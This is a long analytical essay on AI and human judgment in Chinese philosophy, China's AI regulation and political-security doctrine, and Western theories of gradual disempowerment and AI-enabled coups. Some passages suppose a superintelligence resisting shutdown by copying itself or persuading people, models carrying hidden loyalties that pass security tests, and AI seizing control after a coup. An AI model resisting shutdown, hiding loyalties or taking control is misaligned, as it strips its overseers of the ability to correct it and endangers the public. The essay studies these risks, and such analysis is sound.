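Judgment means deciding what is true, right or worth doing in a particular case, and answering for the decision. The philosopher Wang Xiaowei writes in the *Hongqi Wengao* forum that AI is taking over more and more of it, and that people use new products heavily before they have had time to examine the risks. Chinese authors often describe this loss with the verb 让渡 (*rangdu*), "to cede", which can also mean transferring rights. The word fits because people usually give up their judgment voluntarily.

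In a hypothetical case, a company gives a programmer an AI assistant. At first she reads every line it writes. The code is good and her deadlines get shorter, so after a year she reads only the summary and leaves most of the decisions to the assistant. Later she struggles to write a program by herself, and her company can no longer meet its deadlines without the assistant. Then a mistake in her software gives hospital patients the wrong dose of a drug. The company blames the programmer, she blames the assistant, and the assistant's maker cites its terms of use. They all agree that somebody should be held responsible, although nobody made the decision that led to the mistake.

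Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report on superintelligence from Fudan University in Shanghai, compare relying on AI's judgment to Faust's bargain with the devil. People give up their role as those who reason and bear moral responsibility in return for higher productivity, more accurate predictions and false protection from blame. This protection helps to explain why people cede judgment even when nobody forces them, since a doctor who follows the system, for example, is harder to blame than one who overrules it.

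Chinese authors rarely measure how fast skills fade. Wang Xiaowei says that handing over writing, translation, summarising, research and programming to AI could weaken people's thinking, but he gives no figures. Some lost skills matter little. Few people regret doing less mental arithmetic now that calculators are common. The loss is more serious when people need the skill to check the AI's work. Finding a mistake in a program takes almost the same knowledge as writing it, so a programmer who can no longer write code cannot properly supervise an AI coding assistant.

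### A judge with an AI assistant

In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court told lower courts that AI may assist judges but must never decide in their place, however advanced it becomes. Judges may use AI results only for reference and remain responsible for their rulings.

Suppose a judge has 20 minutes to sentence a man for theft. An AI system finds 30 similar cases and suggests 14 months in prison. She can simply sign if she agrees, but she has to explain any disagreement to a senior colleague. After a few hundred cases, she has nearly stopped judging and signs almost everything, though she is still following the rule that a human must make every decision.

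A reliable system makes careless review more likely. A judge who sees 95 good suggestions in a row will probably not study the 96th closely. Yang and colleagues describe the same problem in self-driving cars, where the driver is supposed to take over in an emergency but loses alertness because the car drives so well.

A court could protect her judgment by having her write down a provisional sentence before she sees the system's suggestion, and explain her reasons whether or not the two agree. The court could also switch the system off for one day a month to see whether its judges can still manage without it. These measures would take time, and saving time was one reason for buying the system.

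They might also make some rulings worse. Suppose the system gives a good sentence in 97 cases out of 100 and the judge alone in 92. If she always follows the system, five more defendants in every hundred get a good sentence. Defenders of subjectivity have to explain why those five should get a worse sentence so that she can decide independently. One answer is that a court owes a defendant reasons from someone whom others can question, overrule or dismiss. Another is that the judge could catch some of the system's three mistakes, so that the two together would do better than either alone, but this requires her to have kept her skill.

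### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot can influence a person who has to make an official decision, even though it does not make the decision itself. According to Wang Xiaowei, real relationships involve waiting, misunderstanding, responsibility and putting up with each other, and people may come to prefer a "light relationship" with an AI that requires none of this.

Yang and colleagues discuss the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American who formed an emotional attachment to Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and took his own life two months later. His father sued Google. Yang and colleagues write that the chatbot drew him into a love story and cut him off from the real world. They state this as fact and omit Google's side, so the case is better as an illustration than as proof of what caused his death.

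They explain it with an idea from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who thinks that people become who they are inside close relationships, such as those between mother and child or between lovers. He calls these relationships "bubbles". A chatbot can take the other person's place in a bubble without bearing the responsibility that a parent or partner would. The relationship may then change the person's feelings and values, including those he would need to judge whether it was good for him. Yang and colleagues conclude that regulators cannot treat this danger like an ordinary accident, with a fixed probability and a known amount of harm.

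China's rules on AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 required providers to tell users that they were talking to an AI, remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use and let them leave easily. It barred providers from aiming to replace users' social contacts, control their minds or create dependence. It also required a human employee to take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide.

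Such duties could save lives, but most of them deal with dependence rather than judgment. A woman who talks to her AI companion for 90 minutes every evening would never see the two-hour reminder, even if she let the companion decide whether she should leave her husband. The draft also required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, so a company would study a user's feelings more closely to protect her independence.

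Strict rules could themselves override people's judgment. A lonely widower may know that his AI companion is a program and still enjoy talking to it. If officials banned it for his own good, they would be treating him as someone to look after rather than as a subject who decides how to live. A ban is easier to defend for children, or for people whose attachment has already damaged their ability to choose.

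### Zhao Tingyang, Liu Yongmou and Yang Qingfeng

Three Chinese philosophers complicate the idea that AI is a tool and people need only keep hold of it.

Zhao fears AI more than most Marxists do, but he also rejects the common Western remedy of giving it human values. *What's left for us after AI?* (Bertrand, 2026), an essay for Western readers, quotes his warning that this may be "a suicidal mistake". In his view, people are greedy, compete for power and fight over their values, and a superintelligence that learned these habits could do far more damage than any person.

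Zhao's machine would be dangerous because it was too much like us, whereas the paperclip maximiser is dangerous because its goal is so unlike ours. His warning applies more strongly to attempts to copy human character than to ordinary alignment, which does not require AI to be ambitious or jealous. Sun and Wang, in *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构*, raise a different problem with alignment, that AI's values could in turn shape people's. They describe a process that begins with deception about values and leads to people ceding their sovereignty and AI "colonising" them in reverse.

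In a passage from his 2022 book quoted by Wang Yaqi, Zhao also describes a "pessimistic premonition" that humanity may die of all the good things AI creates before AI becomes our ruler. This is also a fear about human survival, but it doesn't require a hostile machine. People who would fight back against a machine that attacked them might welcome one that did everything for them.

Bertrand quotes Liu Yongmou, a philosopher of technology at Renmin University in Beijing, as saying that humanity's biggest problem is "the machinization of humans, not the humanization of machines". A call-centre worker who must read from a script and is graded on sounding cheerful is already working like a machine. This could happen with very simple software, so preventing superintelligence would not solve the problem Liu describes. His claim that this is the biggest problem is less convincing, because machine-like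 work, however bad, leaves people alive and able to change it.

Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University, who led the work on the report about superintelligence, argues against the tool theory in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025). Yang writes that AI will not simply become a better tool, and that a superintelligence would be a new agent, an "other" that people have to live with. The Fudan report, published in July 2026, adds that the popular view of AI as a tool is short-sighted because it hides risks to people's whole way of existing. In the same month, a *Qiushi* commentary under the pen name Wen Ping (2026) took the opposite position in its title, *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a human tool").

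This dispute matters a great deal for shutting down an AI, the subject of an article by Yang Qingfeng. An ordinary tool can't resist being thrown away, but a superintelligence ordered to shut down might copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to change their minds. Yang objects to "superalignment", the plan to keep a superintelligence aligned with human values, because it requires the weak to defeat the strong. He proposes instead that the machine should treat human beings as its highest end and switch itself off when they ask. But this would require a machine that sincerely held that principle, and alignment researchers have not yet worked out how to build one.

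He also writes that people may have no choice but to trust a superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God. That would mean giving up judgment altogether. The Fudan report is more cautious and proposes an "intelligent contract" between people and AI, in which software monitors for ethical conflicts, suspends any action that causes one and leaves the final decision to human discussion. An "ethicist AI" would put the contract into practice.

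Suppose a hospital's AI must both respect a patient's wishes and keep him alive, and he refuses treatment. Under the contract, the system would stop and let people decide. This protects human judgment only in conflicts that the software detects. If it missed one, nobody would discuss it, so the software would still determine which questions reached people.

### A benevolent superintelligence

Suppose someone builds a wise and kind superintelligence that runs hospitals, courts, schools and the economy better than people ever did. Nobody starves or dies in a war. Everyone can play music, fall in love and hold opinions, but the machine makes every decision that affects other people, and always decides well.

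Someone who cares only about human survival would see no loss. Under the broader definition of existential risk, whether there is a loss depends on which prospects matter. If the best future is the one with the most happiness, this may be it. But if the best future must include self-government, and people could never get that back, the kind machine has caused an existential catastrophe even though nobody died.

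It is also unclear whether people have lost control. Suppose that they vote every ten years on whether to keep relying on AI, and always vote yes. They are formally in control, but after three generations nobody knows how to run a power station or try a murder case, so voting no would be a disaster. By ceding their judgment, they have also lost most of their control.

The usual Marxist diagnosis does not fit this case well, because no capitalist is exploiting anyone and people have the free time that Yuan hopes socialism will bring. He quotes Marx's picture of communist life, in which someone can hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon and criticise after dinner. People could do all of this under the machine, but their criticism would have no effect.

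The loss is clearer in terms of *zhutixing*. People would keep only one of the three roles Li Xiaotong gives them, that of enjoying the benefits. They would no longer make their own history, and their judgment of its value would have no effect. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, in *从科学文化看人工智能发展的“可能”与“应当”*, insist that AI should leave human beings a use of their own. People in this world might love and comfort each other, but nobody would depend on them for a decision.

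Happy people could still object to relying on a benevolent machine, even though they already rely on pilots and surgeons. A patient can choose another surgeon, other surgeons can check the work, and a court can punish negligence. With the machine, nobody outside it would have the skill to check its work or could be held accountable for it.

Even so, whether the loss is worth avoiding depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Many people would choose to be governed by the machine if human self-government had a one in ten chance of destroying the world, but many would keep their freedom if the chance were one in a million. Yuan and the *Hongqi Wengao* contributors do not say how much risk they would accept for humans to remain the subject, partly because they think AI will stay a tool and no such choice will arise.

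### Is subjectivity too vague to regulate by?

An inspector cannot measure *zhutixing* (subjectivity) the way she can measure pollution in a river. *人工智能时代人的主体性危机及其消解* lists reduced free will, self-alienation and the end of privacy among the signs of a "crisis of human subjectivity". A law that banned companies from harming subjectivity could therefore cover almost anything. One official might use it to ban an app that chooses people's dinner, while another might allow an algorithm that decides who gets a mortgage.

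Defenders can reply that laws often protect broad values through narrower duties. Few people can define human dignity exactly, but most understand a rule against reading someone's private letters. To protect subjectivity, a law could require companies and public bodies to name the person responsible for each important decision, keep a record of how it was made and let people appeal to a human. Yang and colleagues recommend several such measures, including logs, audits and final human responsibility in high-risk cases. China's May 2026 policy on AI agents already includes one duty of this kind.

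Regulators could also look for signs that officials are using their own judgment. They could check how long an official spends on each case and how often she rejects the AI's advice, or ask her to handle a few cases without it. But people can cheat such tests. An official whose boss expects her to reject 5 per cent of suggestions could pick which ones at random. Yang and colleagues warn that checks on AI easily become compliance on paper and miss deeper problems such as weakened subjectivity.

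The idea therefore works better as a reason for making rules than as a rule itself. It explains why the judge should write her own view first, and why a company should not design an AI companion to make its users dependent. Writing these narrower rules also requires evidence about which uses of AI damage people's skills, which Chinese philosophy alone cannot provide.

Measurement would not settle whether the subject is each person or the people as a whole. If it is each person, a citizen could appeal to *zhutixing* (subjectivity) against a government office whose algorithm had refused her benefits. If it is the people as a whole, officials could say they were protecting the people's subjectivity while making her decisions for her, especially since the Party claims to represent the people.

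## Political power in Chinese AI policy

Chinese officials often say that people must keep power over AI. Depending on the text, this can mean any of three things:

- *Human power over machines*: people can correct or stop an AI system. An engineer who can shut down a faulty program has this power.
- *Party power over society*: the Communist Party and the state it leads decide what people in China may publish and organise. Officials use this power when they order a company to stop its chatbot criticising the leadership.
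- *National power*: China can develop and use AI without another country blocking it or turning AI against it. A Chinese company that trains its models on Chinese chips adds to this power.

A chatbot that shuts down whenever its operator asks is under human control, but it threatens the Party's power if it tells users about the Tiananmen killings. If the censorship system that protects the Party's power runs on American chips, China still depends on the United States.

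The Supreme People's Court was protecting human power over machines when it said that AI must never decide in a judge's place. Xi Jinping was talking about national power in April 2025, when he told a Politburo study session that China should rely on itself and mobilise resources nationwide for AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative addresses both kinds of power. It calls for human control of AI and opposes using AI to manipulate opinion in other countries or interfere with their social systems. In China's case, protecting the "social system" from foreign interference also protects the Party's rule.

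Official Chinese doctrine uses the term political security (政治安全) for the security of Communist Party rule, the political system and its ideology. Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan, of the China University of Mining and Technology, argue that AI can support political security but can also distance some users from mainstream ideology and weaken people's identification with the political system. Among other remedies, they propose more human gatekeeping over recommendation algorithms. The gatekeepers would be editors or officials who decide what other people see, so a call for human control of AI can also be a call for Party power.

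### Chen Yixin's essay

On 13 September 2026, China's Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI in the magazine of the CAC, the country's internet regulator. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) called it one of Beijing's most detailed warnings yet about AI. Cowhig translated it into English in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026).

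Chen begins with Xi's statements on AI. Xi treats it as a strategic industry, with innovation as the main driving force and security as the baseline. Chen then lists six risks. The last column of this table sorts them by the kind of power at stake, a classification Chen does not make.

| Risk, in Chen's order | What he describes | Power at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Political security | "Hostile forces" use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict | Party power |
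| 2. Cyberattacks | Models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber make it cheaper to find and exploit flaws in software | National power |
| 3. Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies gather data with AI, and Chinese users give sensitive information to foreign models | National power |
| 4. Technological monopoly | Leading countries hold others back with blacklists, export controls and closed models | National power |
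| 5. Social governance | Opaque algorithms amplify bias, automated decisions blur responsibility, and the law falls behind | Partly human power over machines |
| 6. War | AI helps armies find targets and make decisions, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | National power |

Chen puts political security first, although four of his six risks are mainly about national power. Official Chinese lists are usually ordered by importance, and Chen made a similar choice in an earlier list of general threats to China, published in the Party journal *Qiushi* in April 2026. That list started with foreign-backed subversion and ended with the technology contest between great powers, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). But Chen runs the ministry responsible for catching spies and subversives, so his order is weaker evidence of what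 the whole leadership fears most.

According to Chen, hostile forces are using AI to wage "cognitive warfare" (认知战) against China, which directly threatens its political, institutional and ideological security. Cognitive warfare is an attempt to change what a population believes and how it reasons. For example, a foreign agency that wanted to cause a bank run in a Chinese city could generate a video of the bank's manager fleeing abroad and have 10,000 automated accounts, each with its own writing style, complain that their savings are gone. Customers would rush to the bank, be sent away by the police, and redirect their anger from the bank to the Party. Such a campaign once needed a large staff who could write like locals. Chen stresses that AI makes such campaigns cheap and possible on a huge scale.

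A true report of a failing bank could damage the Party's standing as much as a fake one. An official who judges messages by that damage has a reason to suppress both a foreign agency's fake video and a real depositor's complaint. Western governments also fear foreign deepfakes, especially before elections, but an election is supposed to let voters remove the government.

Chen had warned of AI-driven cognitive warfare in an earlier article for the same magazine, as Liu reported in *AI, data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China’s infrastructure, state security chief warns*. He called rumours the most prevalent hazard, but said the biggest hidden risk was an attack on critical infrastructure.

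Thorbecke points out in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that the 2026 essay does not mention human extinction. The essay, by a senior minister, discusses the dangers of AI at length, but none of its six categories is loss of control. In most of them, people use AI against other people. The fifth comes closest to the concern about human judgment, because automated decisions can leave nobody clearly responsible. Other official documents do discuss loss of control, so the lack of a separate category here doesn't prove that Chinese leaders dismiss it.

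Chen's first remedy is the Party's overall leadership, including the principle that the Party manages the internet and data, as the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported. He then calls for departments to work together on AI security and for a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings. His other remedies are more research on chips and basic software, better laws, public campaigns and international cooperation. These measures could help against hackers and spies as well as critics of the Party, but none of the seven headings is a limit on how capable Chinese AI may become.

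Foreign readers may get a milder impression from China Daily's English account, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). It mentions the threat to political security but omits cognitive warfare, the names of the American models and Party leadership as the remedy. It ends with Chen's opposition to "hegemonism" and his wish for fair and open international rules.

According to World Journal, the law professor Henry Gao told the New York Times that Chen's message was that China would never compromise political security for an international safety agreement. That is a plausible reading of Chen's priorities. But an agreement to warn each other about escaped AI agents, for example, would not have to involve censorship, and Chen lists international cooperation among his remedies.

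### From political security to a filing number

Political security affects AI companies mainly through the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in 2023. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. They require these services to uphold the "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or split the country.

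The core socialist values are twelve official virtues, including prosperity, patriotism, freedom and democracy. Testing a chatbot against them requires further instructions, which the standards committee TC260 supplied in a 2024 standard. Its first category of risk covers subversion and separatism but also terrorism and pornography.

Suppose a company in Chengdu wants to release a chatbot. Under that 2024 standard and the filing system, its path would look roughly like this:

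1. The company checks its training data. If more than 5 per cent of the material from a source is illegal or harmful, it must not use that source.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks in the standard. Testers put a sample of 1,000 to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
3. It prepares 500 questions that the model should refuse, such as a request for a leaflet calling for the Party's overthrow. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them.
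4. It prepares another 500 that the model should answer, including questions about China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these, so the company cannot pass by making it silent on politics.
5. It files details of its algorithm, and gives the local CAC office its safety assessment, its test questions and its list of blocked words. Officials test the model themselves and may send it back for changes.
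6. The national CAC reviews the file. If it approves, the service receives a filing number and can open to the public.
7. After the launch, the company must remove illegal content, adjust the model to prevent repeats and report the problem to the authorities.

Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that China's AI rules mainly address political and social risks, including chatbots that say the "wrong" things about Taiwan or Tiananmen. The law does not require companies to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*.

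The pass mark also suits some dangers better than others. A model that gives 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions can still pass. Censors can delete rude remarks about officials if they spread, but if even one answer contains working instructions for a biological weapon, deleting it later may not help. The filing rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal test at OpenAI, and a similar test in China could take place before anyone had to file anything.

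China already has officials who examine models and can block their public release. Adding a test for weapons or deception to that process would probably be easier than setting up a new regulator. Finding examiners who understand these risks would be the difficult part, since checking whether an answer about Taiwan follows the Party line requires different skills from checking whether an agent hides its plans.

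### Control, safety and speed

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) argues that Americans weigh speed against safety, while China weighs it against control. Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. She wrote after Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, when neither government agreed to slow AI down.

A company that holds back a model for three months to find out whether it can design a virus is giving up speed for safety in Lee's sense, but it is giving up speed for control if it spends those months making sure the model won't criticise Xi.

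The history of the 2023 measures supports the Chinese half of her comparison. The first draft, published in April, required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no company could guarantee. The final version, published three months later, required companies only to take effective measures to make content more accurate. It also exempted models that are not offered to the public in China. Officials kept the political rules but loosened others that could have held the industry back.

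Some parts of the government focus on controlling AI and others on promoting it. The CAC, the Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Public Security are responsible for content, spying and public order. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promote AI in factories and offices. After the Third Plenum of July 2024, an analyst told China Media Project that the leadership had come to see AI as an issue of national power, and no longer saw its governance mainly as a matter of public opinion that it could leave to the CAC. But the division between ministries isn't strict. Both economic bodies signed the 2023 measures, and Chen, whose ministry is on the side of control, wants faster research on chips.

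Political control and safety also overlap. According to NDTV, Chinese officials have drafted a cybercrime law that would require companies to stop people from using their models to write malicious code. Such a law would protect hospitals and power stations as well as the Party. Lee's comparison therefore works better as a description of which goal usually comes first than as a claim that China has only one goal.

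In November 2026, Samm Sacks of the American think tank New America argued in the *Financial Times* that state security is only one aim of Chinese AI policy. She was responding to a common claim among Western commentators that American safety researchers want to protect humanity while China wants to protect only the Party. These commentators use the claim to argue against new AI rules in the United States.

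Sacks accepts that Party control and censorship are central to Chinese regulation, and she cites Chen's essay as evidence. But she adds several points that the essay leaves out. Protests by taxi drivers in Wuhan against Baidu's driverless cars got the leadership's attention. Courts have ruled for people who lost their jobs to AI. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court ruled that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for injuries and property damage. Chinese companies also told Sacks they were worried about the new rules on companion chatbots, and some removed their AI agents from app stores. She also mentions a September report linked to the CAC that covers catastrophic loss of control of a superintelligence.

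This evidence refutes the claim that China cares *only* about protecting the Party. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the Party comes first, because Sacks herself says that the Party needs to respond to public demands partly to keep its power. A taxi driver may keep his job because officials fear unrest. He benefits whatever their motive, but the protection may end if his interests conflict with the Party's, for example if he tries to form an independent union.

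### An AI that obeys one government perfectly

A government could own an AI that carries out every order exactly, never deceives its owners and shuts down as soon as they ask. The government could use this AI to fly the army's drones, read private messages, decide who gets a passport and write the news.

The leaders are safe from losing control of this AI because they can stop or correct it whenever they like. Everyone else's safety depends on what the leaders want. A shopkeeper whose passport application it rejects can't switch it off, just as he couldn't if it had escaped human control. The AI's obedience also doesn't protect anyone from a bad order. If a leader wrongly believes that an attack is coming and tells the AI to strike first, it will.

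An AI that always obeyed the Party would be very useful to rulers and very dangerous for the people they rule. Even a dictator needs soldiers to shoot, clerks to process arrests and censors to delete articles, and some of them may refuse, work slowly or warn the victims. An AI that replaced them would not do any of these things, so citizens would lose the protection they get from the government's dependence on its staff. Western writers on AI-enabled coups have the same worry.

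An AI that obeyed the government could still threaten the Party, because the government is not one person. If the AI obeyed only the general secretary, he could use it to dismiss or arrest the rest of the Politburo and take the power that had belonged to the Party. If it obeyed a majority of the Politburo, somebody would have to count the votes and pass on the order, and that person could cheat. A democracy would have a similar problem. An AI that obeyed the current president could help him stay in office after losing an election, while one that obeyed the lawful president would need someone to tell it who had won. Political security therefore requires an obedient AI, rules about who may give it orders, and some way of enforcing those rules.

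When AI is a source of national power, it is safe for the country that owns it and frightening for the others. *Red Lines* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, treats China's advanced AI as a serious and growing threat to American national security, much as Chen treats American models as a threat to China. If both governments had such an AI, they could fight a war that killed millions of people even if both AIs always obeyed.

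### Whose control?

One argument for Party power is that it makes it easier for humans to keep control of machines. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible. A government that locked down whole cities during the pandemic could probably do these things faster than most others.

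The plan works only if officials learn of the problem in time and the AI is running somewhere they can reach. A blackout in China would not stop copies on servers in Brazil. Political control can also delay the news, because an engineer who fears arrest or a local official who fears losing his job has a reason to hide an accident. Kendra Schaefer, in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, expects that China would withhold information after a major AI incident, as its handling of COVID-19 suggests.

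Party control of AI can also be defended as control by the people, because official doctrine holds that the Party rules on their behalf. On this view, Xi does not need to say which humans he means when he calls for AI to stay under human control. The argument is weak because it is unclear how anyone could know that the people agree. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, attributes the quiet of China's AI debate to "control, not consent". The Chinese government makes chatbots refuse to criticise it, so the lack of criticism does not prove that people support it.

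AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* found that Chinese online media gave urgent and credible summaries of four Western essays on advanced AI, but often avoided the subject of Party control. Even careful readers in China may therefore rarely see that subject discussed.

The question is also awkward for Americans, because nobody elected the heads of OpenAI or Anthropic, and their customers don't vote on what a model may refuse to do. But Americans can publicly criticize these companies, sue them, and vote for politicians who promise to regulate them. Chinese citizens can also sue AI companies, and the Supreme People's Court has ruled that such companies can be liable for some kinds of harm. Citizens harmed by a Party order have far less chance of redress, particularly when the order is secret and chatbots have to refuse questions about it.

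## Western arguments about losing power without a rogue AI

Western writers have also asked how people could lose power to AI that obeys them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest answer in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any AI plotting against them or suddenly becoming much more capable. They count this as an existential catastrophe because they think the loss could be permanent.

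The idea is older than their paper. Nick Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included a slow erosion of humanity's potential and core values. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, to the detriment of everything else.

### Why institutions serve people now

Governments and companies serve people partly because people make them, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' need for people's work matters more, though it is less visible. A café sells a nurse coffee because she can pay, and she can pay because a hospital needs her. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy.

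States also need their people. A government that wants skilled taxpayers has to build schools, and one that wants a willing army may have to give its soldiers the vote. The best evidence that this need gives citizens influence comes from "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or other natural resources instead of taxes and tend to give their citizens less say.

But governments also look after people they don't need. Norway has plenty of oil and a strong democracy, although it was a democracy long before it found the oil. Rich countries pay pensions to people who will never work again, partly because pensioners vote and workers expect to grow old, but also because many people think it is right. Beliefs like that could persist after human work is no longer needed, though nobody knows for how long.

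### What changes when AI does the work

Weavers replaced by the power loom could look for work that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could eventually do almost any mental work better and more cheaply than a person.

Competition can produce this outcome even if nobody wants it. If one shipping company has a manager approve every contract, which takes a day, and a rival lets its AI sign in seconds, customers move to the rival, and the first company must copy it or close. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. The law also favours AI in some ways, since employers must pay a minimum wage and social contributions when they hire people but not when they use AI. Students who expect AI to take over a job stop training for it, which leaves employers with fewer qualified people and another reason to use AI.

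*Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an intermediate stage, in which people compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. An editor with an AI assistant might publish more articles than ten reporters. If the assistant also influences which stories she picks and how she covers them, the newspaper's values may change even though she is still its editor.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of loss. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than today, thanks to dividends or state payments, but they control a shrinking share of the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to afford food and housing because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Rising wages would offer little reassurance, because in the paper's simple model wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

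The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is the weakest part of the argument. Critics point out that keeping everyone alive would cost a tiny share of such a productive economy, so even a little remaining human wealth or influence might be enough. The researcher Andrew Critch is much more pessimistic. In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gives a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes the Earth to AGI and dies out as a result. This is a personal estimate, and the outcome would require every step of the argument to hold.

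### Could one institution correct another?

If companies stopped serving people, voters could tell the government to tax the companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because institutions can influence each other for harm as easily as for good. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their wealth to shape laws and public attitudes to smoking.

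A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income from taxes on AI companies. People can buy what they need again, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If the government stopped paying people who protested, they couldn't support themselves by working, and a strike would be pointless because AI does most of the work.

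Some critics ask why institutions' influence on each other shouldn't protect people instead. Institutions serve people fairly well today, so voters could use their power early, for example to ensure that everyone owns shares in AI companies. The paper's main argument that this influence is likely to be harmful is that competition pushes companies, governments and individuals towards AI at the same time. If states agreed to limit that competition, the links between institutions might protect people.

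Culture is harder to correct because it shapes what people want. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering, but may not notice when AI has changed their values. Someone who grew up with an AI companion might see nothing missing from a life without close human friends. The argument is plausible but very hard to test, because people whose values AI has changed might also say they are happy. It could also give officials an excuse to ignore what people say they want.

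### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenario leaves out conflict. In that scenario, feedback loops almost always make things worse, and people mostly watch. But English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička imagines a future struggle between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and wealth depend on AI, and radicals who have lost their jobs or independence to it. The struggle could begin before any superintelligence exists, because people act on what they expect, just as customers can make a bank fail by withdrawing their money when they believe it will.

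The charge of passivity is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and say that people can still intervene, but they expect AI to help governments predict protests and stop them early. Jedlička's historical cases are mixed evidence. The machine-breakers did not stop mechanisation, but the screenwriters, who wanted rules on AI rather than its abolition, are a more promising example.

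Defenders of the gradual scenario sometimes compare humanity's future to the position of the British king. Officials still collect taxes in his name, but he has no real say in how much they collect or how they spend it. Critics reply that English kings fought to keep their power, and that Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. If people fought as hard as those kings did, the change would look less gradual and more like the AI takeover that others fear.

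Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Communist Party's grip on China's economy may let it control how companies use AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that hold back on AI would become weaker than those that don't, so the most powerful states might be those whose people had the least influence.

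### Would the owners lose power as well?

Many critics accept that most people could lose power but deny that everyone would. If every AI does what its owner wants, the owners stay in charge. The shareholders of a company run entirely by AI could still tell it to build hospitals or yachts. On this view, the outcome would be rule by a small number of people.

Defenders reply that most AI will serve institutions, and that the people at the top often have less power than they seem to. A chief executive who slows her company down to keep humans involved may lose her job to someone who won't. Shareholders rarely know what their companies are doing, and they own anything only because the state enforces their rights. Someone who loses her savings today can support herself by going back to work, but she couldn't do that in an economy without human jobs.

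This reply is convincing for a company with many competitors but weaker for a dictator with no rivals at home, who can keep making decisions himself even if he makes them slowly. Which outcome is more likely may therefore depend on the amount of competition.

People can easily miss this distinction when they speak of "human control", because a country where one family gave orders to every AI would still be under human control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale for human influence over civilisation, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence, but acknowledges that the scale doesn't measure how that influence is distributed.

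### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. Until now, anyone planning a coup has needed a lot of help. The coup by Soviet hardliners against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed within days. The elite troops the plotters were counting on refused to storm the Russian parliament, whereas armed drones that always obeyed the plotters would have attacked.

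Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- *Open loyalty*: a head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only him, so he no longer needs human supporters.
- *Secret loyalty*: the head of an AI company builds a model that secretly serves him. The army installs it in its robots, which pass every security test and later turn on the government.
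- *Exclusive access*: a few people in a government or an AI company keep the best AI for themselves, and use its skill at hacking, persuasion and weapons design to gain more and more power.

They want AI companies to make and enforce rules against such misuse, check their models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading AI projects more closely and buy AI for critical jobs from more than one supplier. If three companies supplied an army's robots, for example, a secret loyalty in one company's model would affect only some of the robots.

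Some of these safeguards conflict with other safety measures. Sharing a powerful model with more people makes it harder for one group to monopolise, but also makes it easier to steal. An AI that refuses to help with a coup must sometimes disobey the people in charge, which may worry anyone who fears losing control of AI. It can refuse and still remain under human control if it only declines to act and never resists being shut down or retrained. But a plotter could then retrain it to obey him, so the safeguard also depends on who is allowed to retrain it.

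A coup could also make it easier for AI itself to take over. A plotter who replaces the army with AI has to trust the AI completely, because he has removed the people who could have stopped it. If the AI turned out to have goals of its own, it would already control the weapons.

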